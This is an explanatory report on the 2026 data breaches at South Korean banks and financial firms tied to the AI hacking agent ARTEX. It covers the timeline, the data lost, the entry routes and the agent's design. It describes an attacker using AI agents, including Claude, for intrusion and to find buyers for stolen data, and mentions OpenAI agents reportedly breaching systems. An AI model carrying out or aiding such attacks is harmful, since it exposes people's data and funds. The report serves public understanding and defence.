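# The 2026 breaches at South Korean banks linked to the Chinese-developed AI hacking tool ARTEX

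## What happened at South Korean banks in autumn 2026?

In late September and early October 2026, one or more intruders broke into computer systems at South Korean banks and other financial firms and took customers' personal data. Shinhan Bank reported its breach on 30 September, and KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank and several other firms followed within days. Park reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) that by 14 October the breaches had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 records. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing computer security that a Chinese developer had put on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year. The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike then found infrastructure linked to the campaign and records of the suspected attacker's sessions with AI coding tools.

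The Shinhan Bank breach was small for a South Korean data breach. It affected 25,000 customers, compared with nearly 3 million at the credit card company Lotte Card and more than 33 million accounts at the retailer Coupang (The Straits Times, *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says*, 2026). The bank case attracted attention abroad because of the method. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called it the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector, and quoted President Lee Jae Myung as saying that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease.

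### Penetration testing, language models and agents

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals follow much the same steps without permission, and software cannot determine whether its user has it. The Korea Times article *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists the steps of a conventional attack as identifying targets, probing their networks, finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. ARTEX's GitHub page carried a notice, which users could ignore, reserving the tool for personal learning, code research and local technical checks and warning against tests on live systems, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Mun Chong-hyun, a director at the cybersecurity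 firm Genians, said several recent attacks in South Korea used AI tools first shared for defence.

A large language model, such as Claude from the US company Anthropic or the Chinese model DeepSeek, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, reason and produce code. On its own, it only returns text, so it can explain how to check a web server for known flaws but cannot send anything to that server.

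In an AI agent, a language model plans a step, the surrounding program carries it out with a software tool such as a vulnerability scanner, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. This loop can run many times with little human input. Attackers mostly gain speed and breadth, because an agent can try many routes into a network in quick succession, while a person working by hand follows one or two leads at a time.

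ARTEX is an agent without a language model of its own. The user chooses which outside model it uses for reasoning, known as its back-end model, and the options include ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also be connected to other companies' models. Several reports describe the attacker as a user of Claude Code, but CrowdStrike's findings, as Lee summarised them in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), also include DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6. The use of Claude Code therefore does not show which company's model did the reasoning at any given step.

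In CrowdStrike's account, a person chose to carry out the "AI-driven" attacks on South Korean finance. Adam Meyers, the company's senior vice president for counter-adversary operations, described a human adversary who used AI agents to reach many targets in a very short time. Two other incidents from 2026 instead involved an AI company's own agents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australian officials said in September that OpenAI agents had broken into a government health system.

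### Core banking and supporting systems

A bank's core banking system holds its accounts and processes its transactions. Banks also run supporting systems, such as a service for loan brokers or a work tool for employees. South Korea's network separation rule requires financial firms to keep internal systems apart from the internet, but a service for outside brokers is of little use unless they can reach it from outside the bank.

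Shinhan's intruder got in through such a service by bypassing its login authentication, according to The News International's *South Korea bank data breach* (2026). Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, saw the same pattern across the series of breaches. He told Lee that supporting networks have weaker security than core ones, and that the attackers had come in "through a window" and so took only some of the information.

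The attackers' route largely explains what they stole. They took Shinhan customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and borrowing limits, roughly what one would expect a loan broker's service to hold. Criminals can use those details to build a persuasive, personalised scam, but would need more to move money out of an account.

On 5 November, regulators said that thieves had also taken an estimated 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses (*Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, The Korea Times, 2026). Their customers' funds remained intact. The announcement did not link these later thefts to ARTEX.

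### The FSC, the FSS and the FSI

Three bodies with similar names share responsibility for the security of South Korea's financial sector. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) is the government body that sets financial policy and rules. During the breaches, it called the banks in for meetings and published running totals of the firms and records affected.

The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the watchdog for financial firms, began an emergency on-site inspection at Shinhan to find out what the intruder had taken and how.

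The Financial Security Institute (FSI) assesses and supports the cybersecurity of financial firms. Firms regularly use its online assessment system to submit the results of their own checks on how well they protect customers' credit information, along with supporting documents, according to 东方财富网's *韩国金融业安全“守门人”遭黑客攻破 金融委员会称泄露虽少但性质严重* (2026). In November an intruder broke into that system. Officials said the attack may have compromised information about firms' security status, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026). Such a leak would differ from the loss of customers' phone numbers because a record of firms' weak defences could help whoever attacks them next.

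None of the three runs the criminal case. That belongs to the police, whose National Office of Investigation set up a dedicated team.

### Chronology

- 30 September: Shinhan Bank reported its breach, the first to come to light.
- 1 October: Shinhan apologised publicly and regulators began an urgent inspection, as Lee reported in *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers* (2026).
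- 2 October: KB Kookmin Bank disclosed a leak and the FSC met the banks; The Straits Times relayed a report by the Yonhap news agency that the Shinhan attackers had probably used AI agents.
- 4 October: President Lee ordered a thorough investigation across banks, finance companies and public agencies, according to The News International.
- 6 October: The president said there were signs that AI agents had played a part in at least some of the attacks, and police announced a team of 28 investigators, Smalley reported.
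- 7 October: CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).
- 8 October: ARTEX's developer announced that the project would become closed-source and receive no more updates, as Colliander reported in *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker* (2026).
- 9 October: Reuters found the tool's GitHub page gone, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).
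- 9 October: Police enlarged their team to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, as Jhoo reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (2026).
- 14 October: The FSC put the number of affected firms at 16, in the count that Park reported.
- 19 October: The head of the FSS promised thorough investigations and stronger cybersecurity at financial firms, according to The Korea Herald's *FSS chief vows stronger cybersecurity after data breaches* (2026).
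- 28 October: Daishin Securities, Mirae Asset Global Investments and the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb reported breaches, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korean financial firms confirm data breach of customer data* (2026).
- 5 November: The FSC announced a new total of 40 incidents at 37 firms since 30 September, with more than 470,000 records leaked, The Korea Times reported.
- 10 November: The FSI's own leak became public, a day after the institute detected it, according to The Korea Times.
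- 30 November: The Korea Exchange, which runs the stock market, said that malicious code in its corporate disclosure platform had leaked the details of 138 people, as reported in The Korea Times' *KRX disclosure platform infected with malicious code, leaks info of 138 people* (2026).

The 14 October count covered attacks in which the authorities suspected AI agents. The much larger 5 November count covered every data leak that financial firms had reported since the end of September, whatever its cause. The reports on the FSI and the Korea Exchange do not mention ARTEX. The list as a whole therefore does not show a single campaign that kept growing.

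The published totals also differ. On 30 November The Korea Times, citing the civic group Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice, reported 20 incidents at 19 institutions affecting 110,000 people, well below what the FSC had announced more than three weeks earlier. One person can have several records, which might explain part of the gap between 110,000 people and 470,000 records, but not the gap between 19 institutions and 37. For breaches suspected of involving AI, 16 firms is the better-supported figure, though investigators did not necessarily find ARTEX at all 16.

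### A Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese state

ARTEX was open to the public until its developer closed it, so its presence on a victim's network reveals very little about who the intruder was and does not show that China carried out the breaches. On the day CrowdStrike published, Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Information Security, told Lee that the attacker remained unknown and that anyone in the world could download and modify some Chinese AI models with relatively weak safeguards.

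CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker was likely a Chinese speaker motivated by money, but it did not attribute the activity to any named adversary. This is a narrower claim than some headlines made. According to Claims Journal, CrowdStrike based its assessment on the use of ARTEX and the Chinese-language prompts it had observed. The prompts are the better evidence, for the reason Lim gave. CrowdStrike also thought the suspect was probably in Guangdong province. That location would not by itself link the attacker to the Chinese government, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that officials directed or knew of the work. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

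A second CrowdStrike report has made the confusion easier. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a group that CrowdStrike does connect with China. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and the activity that CrowdStrike observed from the group's ARTEX controller began on 17 October, more than two weeks after Shinhan reported its breach. Both campaigns used ARTEX, but CrowdStrike called VAPOR PANDA's campaign espionage and described the bank intruder as unknown and probably after money.

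## Which firms were breached, and what data was exposed?

The 16 firms on the FSC's 14 October list, which Park reported, range from three of the country's largest commercial banks to a cryptocurrency exchange that lost the data of seven members. On 4 October, 예 (2026) gave figures for seven of the firms in *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출*. Later reports correct one of those figures and add several others. A dash in the table means the figure is missing, not zero.

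Savings banks are smaller lenders that take deposits, while credit finance companies lend without taking deposits. PFCT and Mouda run online platforms that match borrowers with investors. The Korean Federation of Community Credit Cooperatives is the umbrella body for the cooperatives known as Saemaeul Geumgo.

| Type | Firm | People or records affected | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Shinhan Bank | 25,729 customers | Names, phone numbers, annual incomes, loan limits; 66 resident registration numbers |
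| Bank | KB Kookmin Bank | 2,210 people (first count: 119) | Personal data |
| Bank | Hana Bank | 89 customers | Personal data |
| Bank | BNK Busan Bank | 11 outsourced developers | Names, phone numbers |
| Savings bank | Yegaram | About 40,000 customers (estimate) | Names, dates of birth, contact details |
| Savings bank | Welcome | Up to 2,200 corporate records | Company names; contact persons' names, emails and phone numbers |
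| Savings bank | OK | 250 customers, then 268 more | First leak: names, account numbers, addresses, employers, incomes, loan amounts and other application details |
| Savings bank | DB | — | — |
| Credit finance | Hyundai Capital | 146 home-loan agents | Names, mobile numbers, emails, agent numbers, resident registration numbers |
| Credit finance | KDB Capital | — | — |
| Online lending platform | PFCT | About 300 customers | Personal data |
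| Online lending platform | Mouda | — | Possibly personal and credit information |
| Electronic financial services | Brightfix | — | — |
| Cryptocurrency | Streami (GOPAX exchange) | — | Personal data |
| Cryptocurrency | Pravang | 7 members | Names, emails, mobile numbers and five other items |
| Cooperative federation | Korean Federation of Community Credit Cooperatives | — | Personal data |

Not all of these people were customers. The 11 people at BNK Busan were developers working for an outside contractor, and the Welcome breach exposed the details of contact persons at its corporate clients. At Hyundai Capital, the intruder attacked a page where customers look up home-loan agents, so the agents' details leaked. The company said the attack had not reached ordinary customers' data or its internal systems, according to *5대 은행 이어 저축은행·캐피탈도 뚫렸다⋯금융권 덮친 '해킹 공포'* (전, 2026).

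Several counts rose as the firms kept checking. KB Kookmin's went from 119 in the early reports to 2,210, according to *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다* (전, 2026), published on 29 October. OK Savings Bank had a provisional count of about 183 on 13 October, according to *OK저축은행·새마을금고도 개인정보 유출* (구, 2026), and announced 250 two days later. On the morning of 15 October, an intruder attacked another OK website, for mobile deposit services, for four hours and took the data of 268 more customers, according to *OK저축은행, 고객 268명 금융정보 추가 유출 확인* (이, 2026).

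### Attempts without a confirmed leak

The table leaves out Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which were attacked but said they had quickly blocked the intruder and found no leak. They made these statements in the first days of October, when firms were still searching their systems, and a similar statement by the credit cooperatives' federation turned out to be wrong. According to 예's report of 4 October, the federation had detected an access attempt from the same internet address as the Shinhan attacker and said it had prevented any leak, but ten days later it was on the FSC's list.

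The early assessment of Woori and NH has lasted longer. On 7 December, *산업은행 해킹 피해 공식 확인···개인신용정보 13개 항목 유출* (김, 2026) listed eight banks with confirmed leaks, and neither was among them.

### Why the totals differ

Reports differ on how many firms were breached, mostly because of when each count was made and what the reporter chose to include. On 7 October, Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, named five: Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana, BNK Busan and Yegaram. Two days earlier, Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, had counted seven: the same five plus Welcome and Hyundai Capital.

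PFCT and Mouda bring the number of firms with leaks to nine. This excludes Woori and NH, where the incidents were attempts, not leaks. Both platforms posted website notices on 29 September about intrusions two days earlier. They therefore disclosed the intrusions before Shinhan's report, but the press did not cover them until 4 October. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the two cases belonged to the same wave of AI-assisted attacks, according to 홍 (2026), in *웰컴저축銀 법인고객 정보 2000여건 유출…온투업 2곳도 뚫렸다*. The FSC later added both to its list, while still investigating whether one attacker was behind all 16 cases.

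OK Savings Bank and the cooperatives' federation brought the number of affected firms to 11. The FSC then added DB Savings Bank, KDB Capital, Brightfix, Streami and Pravang on 14 October, bringing the total to 16 (뉴스토마토, *DB저축·산은캐피탈도 뚫렸다…금융사 AI 해킹 피해 16곳으로 확대*, 2026).

The totals for people and records need some arithmetic. On 4 October, the known counts of individuals, in the order Shinhan, Yegaram, KB Kookmin, Hana, Hyundai Capital and BNK Busan, were:

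25,729 + 40,000 + 119 + 89 + 146 + 11 = 66,094

Shinhan and Yegaram account for 65,729 of these, or 99.4 per cent, while the other four firms account for only 365 combined. Yegaram's figure was a rounded estimate, and a 1 per cent error in it would change the total by 400, more than the four smaller figures put together. The early total therefore gives almost no indication of how widely the attacks had spread.

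Adding Welcome's maximum of 2,200 corporate records gives 68,294, which explains a total of 68,000, though that total counts people and records together. Park's figure of "more than 67,000" people falls between 66,000 and 68,000. A difference of that size is unsurprising because the Yegaram and Welcome figures were both approximate.

The figures in the table add up to only about 71,000, compared with the FSC's figure of about 100,000, even with KB Kookmin's higher count and both leaks at OK Savings Bank included. The remaining 29,000 or so presumably come from the firms without a figure, from upward revisions at other firms, or from people with more than one record. No published breakdown shows which explanation is correct.

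### Totals after mid-October

By 29 October the number of firms had risen to 20, with the addition of Mirae Asset Life, Daishin Securities, Mirae Asset Global Investments and the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb. Daishin had the largest confirmed loss of the four, with personal and credit information on 38,490 customers. Mirae Asset Global Investments said that ordinary investors' data had not leaked, and Bithumb was still investigating whether it had lost any data. On 30 November a civic group used a count of 19 institutions and 110,000 people, which was probably already out of date because it is close to the late-October figures.

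The FSC's announcement of 5 November covered 40 incidents at 37 firms, reported between 30 September and 3 November. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026) put the number of leaked records at about 473,000. Electronic financial businesses were the largest group, with ten firms, whereas the October list had only one, Brightfix. The 37 firms also included five savings banks, five investment firms, four banks, three insurers and three cryptocurrency businesses.

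That is an increase of about 373,000 records in three weeks. Daishin's customers and the people KB Kookmin added to its count account for about 41,000 of them. Firms that were not on the October list may well account for most of the rest. The November total of 473,000 is not limited to suspected AI attacks, so it is not the number of records taken with ARTEX.

*3개 PG업체 해킹에 '결제 취소사유'까지 털렸다* (손, 2026) reported on 24 November that intruders had hacked three companies that process payments for online shops, and that the leaked records included even customers' reasons for cancelling a payment. In December the Korea Development Bank, a state-owned policy bank and the parent of KDB Capital, confirmed that hackers had taken 13 types of personal credit information. This brought the number of banks with confirmed leaks since late September to at least eight, by 김's count. The FSC had counted four a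 month earlier. The other banks added since then were Sh Suhyup, Jeonbuk and Jeju.

### Account numbers, card numbers and identity numbers

On 14 October the FSC said the leaked data included names, contact details, resident registration numbers and email addresses. It had found no leak of payment information, such as account or card numbers, that could lead directly to fraudulent payments.

Less than a day later, OK Savings Bank contradicted the FSC's statement on account numbers. On 15 October the bank listed them among the data taken from 250 loan applicants, along with birth dates, addresses, employers, annual incomes and loan amounts, according to 뉴스토마토's *OK저축은행, 250명 고객정보 유출* (2026). The bank had warned the FSS of a possible leak on 13 October but was still confirming its extent. The FSC's statement was probably accurate about what officials had confirmed by then, but it should not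 be treated as final.

Reports of the November announcement contradict each other. The Korea Times, carrying an English-language Yonhap story, reported that the leaked data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. In 도's account, names, resident registration numbers and account numbers were among the most common items leaked, and regulators had not found a leak of account passwords or similar data that would permit fraudulent payments. The second version is much more credible. Shinhan had acknowledged the loss of names on 1 October, the FSC had listed names and resident registration numbers two weeks later, and OK Savings Bank had confirmed that account numbers were leaked. The English version appears to have mistakenly given examples of the leaked data as examples of data that was not leaked.

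Regulators have not confirmed that the attackers took card data from the 16 firms. By 14 October the FSC had found no evidence that card numbers had leaked, and the November list of common items does not include them.

Resident registration numbers certainly leaked at two of the firms, and the FSC's general statement does not rule out such leaks at others. Shinhan lost 66 of the numbers, along with 97 items of "linking information", a coded identifier that lets different online services recognise the same person. Hyundai Capital lost loan agents' numbers. Even a small leak of these numbers matters, because South Koreans use them to prove their identity and cannot replace them as easily as a password or a bank card.

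### Fraud risk and confirmed losses

The main danger to customers is a personalised scam, such as a call from someone posing as a loan adviser. FSC Chairman Lee Eog-weon said in early October that he could not rule out phone or text scams, and on 6 October authorities issued a "caution"-level alert telling customers of the affected firms to watch for phishing and loan scams (Jun, 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*).

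There is direct evidence that the suspected attacker wanted to sell the data. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found this person had asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups that trade in stolen data. It is unclear whether a sale took place. A buyer could combine the records with data from older breaches, which would make even a list of only names and birth dates from Yegaram more useful.

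Attackers could also use the stolen information in another intrusion. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University suggested to Lee that the attacks may have been a first test for weaknesses, and that the intruders may use what they learned in larger attacks. This was a warning rather than a finding, and later breaches alone do not confirm it, since a different attacker could have carried them out.

Thieves have stolen money, but so far the firms have borne most of the losses. The 1 billion won in the November announcement came from accounts in which firms pool customers' funds: internet-connected cryptocurrency wallets, loyalty points and deposits at online lending platforms. The victims were identified as small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic financial businesses and online lending platforms, not the brokerages and insurers that The Korea Times named. As of November, regulators had seen no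 losses to individual users.

Pravang, a crypto exchange already on the FSC's list of 16, detected abnormal withdrawals on 24 October and found that about 100 million won in users' assets had gone from its internet-connected wallet, according to *가상자산 거래소 잇단 보안사고…프라뱅, 이용자 자산 1억원 해킹 피해* (홍, 2026). *프라뱅, 해킹으로 회원 7명 개인정보 유출···서비스 잠정 중단* (한, 2026) reported that the exchange suspended its service and promised to replace the money from its own funds. Users will be repaid only if it has enough money. The theft came ten days after the FSC had named Pravang as a victim of a data breach, and 한 described two separate hacking incidents, so the theft is not evidence that the bank intruder also stole money.

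Losses from phishing scams are harder to detect than losses from payment fraud, because a victim may not know which breach supplied the caller's information and a criminal can wait months before using it. The lack of confirmed customer losses in early November is therefore an encouraging sign about payment fraud, but a much weaker one about phishing.

### Scale compared with earlier breaches

The October total of 100,000 records is about 0.3 per cent of the 33 million users affected by last year's breach at Coupang. The November total of 473,000, which includes unrelated cases, is about 1.4 per cent. A breach at the streaming service Tving in June 2026 was larger than Coupang's, affecting nearly 40 million users. The percentages are rough because the financial totals count records, while the Coupang figure counts users.

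The number of firms affected is more unusual than the number of people. In the 32 months from January 2024 to the end of August 2026, financial and electronic financial firms reported 36 cyber incidents to the FSS, according to figures 예 cited from a lawmaker's office. They reported 40 in the five weeks from 30 September. Some of the increase must be due to the search for breaches, because regulators had ordered firms to inspect their systems and given them the attacker's internet addresses to look for.

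## How did the attacker get into the banks' systems?

At the large banks, the attacker got in through supporting systems. iNews24's *업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'* (2026) named the entry points at four of these banks: a loan-broker service at Shinhan, an employee work system at KB Kookmin, a sales-support system at Hana, and a web page linked to the staff's mobile sales-support system at BNK Busan. Park reported that the attackers had repeatedly probed such systems instead of trying to break into core networks directly.

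Much less is public about the other 12 firms on the FSC's October list. The pattern may not hold for every one of them, because at Hyundai Capital, and in the second leak at OK Savings Bank, the intruder used web pages apparently meant for customers. The FSS and the FSI were still investigating the routes of entry on 14 October, according to *"16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토"* (박, 2026).

### Shinhan Bank's service for loan brokers

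A loan broker finds borrowers and passes their applications to a bank. Shinhan ran a service on its mobile website where brokers could check the progress of their customers' applications. The service was open to the internet and needed customer data, because brokers had to see whose application they were checking and how much the bank might lend. Lee reported that the platform handled borrowers' credit profiles and loan information.

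Herald Economy's *대출모집인 전용 서비스 '보안 구멍'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the break-in. It reports that the attacker studied how a service for loan brokers worked, bypassed its identity check, and then made repeated look-ups to collect customers' records. People in the banking industry told the newspaper that the weakness was in the design, which let brokers look up customers' loans through the website.

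Collecting the records of 25,000 people takes far more look-ups than a broker would make in a normal day. Herald Economy expected the investigation to examine whether Shinhan could adequately detect and block repeated queries and connections from unusual addresses.

Early reports suggested another method, credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one service and tries them on another, usually with automated logins. *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) described suspicions that the attacker had used a server with apparent traces of ARTEX for this purpose. If credential stuffing had worked at Shinhan, the intruder would have logged in as a real broker. But Shinhan said the intruder had bypassed authentication, which fits Herald Economy's account better than it fits credential stuffing. Credential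 stuffing may still have played a part at other firms.

Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Park that the AI agents had targeted servers run by partner companies rather than the banks' main systems. That does not quite fit Shinhan's case. Outside partners used the service, but the bank hosted it on its own website and was therefore responsible for securing it.

### KB Kookmin Bank's system for employees

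At KB Kookmin, the intruder entered a mobile work-support system for employees, which had no connection with customers' internet or mobile banking, according to 도 (2026) in *신한은행 이어 KB국민은행도 뚫렸다⋯고객정보 100여건 유출*. Staff who work away from their desks need a system that accepts connections from outside the office, and they usually need customer data to help customers. 윤 (2026) wrote in *신한은행 이어 KB국민은행도 뚫렸다* that this internal system had received less security attention than the channels customers use.

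The bank first reported a leak of names, phone numbers, addresses and encrypted resident registration numbers. On 2 October, KB Kookmin and Hana said that no information about customers' financial transactions had leaked.

KB Kookmin's notice of 26 October added 1,631 customers and 460 current and former staff to those affected, and the leaked data now included account numbers, deposit balances, loan balances, overdue card debts and credit grades, according to NewsTomato's *국민은행 해킹 정보유출 2210명으로 확대* (2026). The bank said the items varied from person to person, with about four leaked for most customers. It attributed the higher count to a closer examination of the same breach, not to a second attack, according to The Korea Times' *KB Kookmin Bank finds 2,091 more people affected by data leak* (2026). A bank official apologised for initially misjudging the scale.

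The intruder entered a sales-support system at Hana, and the leaked data included customers' resident registration numbers, workplaces and contact details. Shinhan and Hyundai Capital are also known to have lost resident registration numbers. KB Kookmin lost them in encrypted form, which protects customers unless the attacker also obtains the key.

### Did the indirect route limit the losses?

Hwang Suk-jin, the Dongguk University professor who compared the route to a window, told Lee that it did. A broker's service, for example, needs the details of current loan applicants but not every account holder's full records.

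Hwang gave this explanation on 7 October, when KB Kookmin's count still stood at 119. It holds up well as far as money is concerned, because a system for viewing customer files does not need to be able to make transfers, and the FSC had found no fraudulent transfers by mid-October.

Even a supporting system can hold sensitive data. KB Kookmin's employee system exposed balances and credit grades, which are among the most sensitive information a bank holds about a customer. Shinhan lost the data of more than 25,000 people through a single look-up service, over ten times as many as KB Kookmin. Besides the route in, the number of records an intruder can collect from a supporting system depends on what the system will return to one user and how soon somebody notices.

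### SQL injection and missing checks

Public accounts of the campaign name two kinds of weakness, both of them long familiar to security specialists.

The first is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving instructions to a database. When a visitor types something into a search box, the website often puts the visitor's words into an SQL instruction and sends it to the database. On a badly built site, the database can run part of the visitor's input as an instruction, which may reveal records that the visitor has no right to see. Programmers can prevent this by sending the instruction and the input separately, so that the database treats the input only as data.

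*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) includes an interview with CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, who named SQL injection among the tasks that the attacker's AI tools had handled. He was describing the campaign in general, but the published accounts of the Shinhan breach point to a different fault.

That fault was a failure of authentication, which checks who a user is, for example through a password and a code sent to a phone. It may also have been a failure of authorization, which checks what that user may see or do. A broker's service needs both, because even a genuine broker who has logged in should see only his or her own customers.

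Shinhan's statement concerns only authentication, but the size of the loss suggests that authorization failed as well. If the service had let each broker look up only their own customers, getting past the login once would probably have exposed only one broker's customers. This is an inference, and investigators may find another explanation.

### Systems that the banks may not have tested

Large banks pay for penetration testing, but Meyers suggested that some firms might have tested too few of their systems. He told Moon that if they tested the central banking system but not the employee or API systems, they left the untested systems exposed. An API is an interface through which programs exchange data, and it can be easy to overlook because customers don't see it.

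Meyers made this point conditionally and gave no test records from any bank, and his company sells security products. But the regulators' plans support him. Financial firms must already have an outside body test their computer systems at least once a year. In November, according to 도, the FSC proposed requiring these tests to cover every external connection directly or indirectly related to electronic financial transactions. The FSC would have little reason to propose this if the annual tests already covered them all.

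The FSC also singled out areas where recent breaches had mostly occurred or that firms might have neglected, including authentication and access-control systems, APIs for sales and management, and systems set up for development, testing or temporary use.

Testing helps only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds, because an attacker can use a known weakness just as well as an undiscovered one. Korean banks have been finding about 1,000 weaknesses a year and have left some unrepaired into a third year, according to 서 and 박 (2026), in *'AI 해킹, 발등의 불인데' 은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생*.

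Intruders also tried to breach Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, but neither has confirmed a leak. At a parliamentary audit on 19 October, the lawmaker Han Min-soo asked the head of the FSS, Lee Chan-jin, why these two had withstood the attacks when Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had not. Lee credited attention to the basics, according to *이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시"* (임, 2026). The banks said that Woori's authentication relied on designated tablets or smartphones, and that NongHyup had no separate external system for loan brokers.

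Both explanations fit the known routes of entry. NongHyup had no broker service like the one that failed at Shinhan, and a stolen password alone would presumably not have been enough at Woori. However, the two banks are explaining their own success, and the attacker may have tried less hard there. Han asked the FSS to verify that the measures had worked before recommending them to other firms.

### The review of 555 firms

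After the first breaches, regulators sent financial firms a 12-item checklist and asked them to check themselves against it and correct any faults by 8 October. The items included weaknesses in internet-facing systems, authentication and authorization, real-time security monitoring, and whether the firm had blocked the attacker's known addresses.

The FSC announced the results on 14 October. Of 555 firms, 425 reported that their security was adequate and 130, or 23.4 per cent, reported deficiencies. 박 listed the main ones:

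- Firms had not installed security patches, the updates with which software makers repair known flaws.
- They managed old systems poorly after the manufacturer had stopped supporting them. Such systems usually get no more patches, so any new flaw stays open.
- They had no real-time security monitoring, which makes it more likely that an intruder can work unnoticed at night or over a weekend.
- Some systems that outsiders could reach lacked authentication or authorization checks.
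- Important services lacked stronger authentication, such as a second proof of identity on top of a password.

The deficiencies were relatively common at small firms with limited security capacity, especially online lending platforms and electronic financial businesses such as payment companies. Park reported that Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, found it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings.

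The fourth fault on the list closely resembles what happened at Shinhan, but the review cannot show that a given fault caused a given breach. The FSC published only totals for the whole sector. It did not say which firms had which faults, or how many of the 16 breached firms were among the 130. At least 114 firms had deficiencies but no breach on the October list. Investigators would need evidence from a firm's own systems to show that a fault such as missing patches caused its breach. Even showing that missing patches made a break-in more likely would require comparing how common they were at breached firms and at the rest.

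The concentration of faults at small firms also does little to explain the breaches at the large banks. The intruder got into Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana even though the three together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025, according to Park.

The figure of 130 may well be too low, because the firms checked themselves during a crisis, with a deadline eight days after Shinhan reported its breach. Some reports nevertheless describe the review as an inspection. At the October audit, Han argued that somebody should verify whether the other 425 firms were free of weaknesses, since a firm cannot easily find all its own gaps. Lee Chan-jin replied that he had ordered a new survey of the systems that firms expose to the outside.

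A firm can also overlook a system it has forgotten it owns. Under the wider check that regulators announced in November, firms had until 30 November to check the external connections of systems listed in their registers, and have until 31 December to check those of unlisted systems.

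## What is ARTEX, and who made it?

ARTEX stands for Autonomous Red Team Expert, according to *AI滲透測試工具襲南韓金融業 中文指令如何跨國界* (林, 2026). A red team is a group that plays the attacker in a security exercise. The developer published the tool on GitHub on 26 July 2026, about two months before Shinhan Bank reported its breach, according to *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026).

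ARTEX's developer uses the GitHub handle Autumn-27, which some reports shorten to Autumn. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer denies any connection with the attacks, and writing the tool is not evidence of using it against the banks.

The developer's account also publishes an earlier security project, a popular asset scanner, which maps the systems an organisation has on the internet. Penetration tests usually begin with this kind of mapping. The internet-scanning company Censys estimates that ARTEX collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, within ten weeks. In September it won a Chinese contest for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, 정 reported. People were using ARTEX maliciously by August at the latest, according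 to YAC News's summary of an FBI alert.

### How the tool works

Digital Matters' *What Is ARTEX?* (2026) combines descriptions of ARTEX's design from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the cloud security company Wiz. A main agent directs planner agents, which choose the next step, and worker agents, which carry it out with standard security tools. All of the agents use a shared graph that links facts about the target, the findings so far and the remaining goals.

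In penetration testing, the usual agent loop starts by surveying which systems the target exposes to the internet and what software they run. The back-end model then proposes a weakness such a system might have, a worker agent tests it, and the model uses the result, even if it is only an error message, to choose what to try next.

林 compares the language model to a brain and the security tools to hands. ARTEX connects the two and keeps a shared record, stored as a graph. The record helps because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a survey of a large company produces far more. One agent can use the graph to follow up a lead that another found an hour earlier.

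Because the source code was open, users could also alter the agents' roles, the tools and the order of work, 정 reported.

### What an agent adds to a vulnerability scanner

An ordinary vulnerability scanner covers mainly the first part of the loop. It checks the systems it finds against a list of known flaws and lists possible matches. A person then has to work out which matches are real and whether an attacker could combine two minor flaws into a serious one. An agent can attempt both jobs itself.

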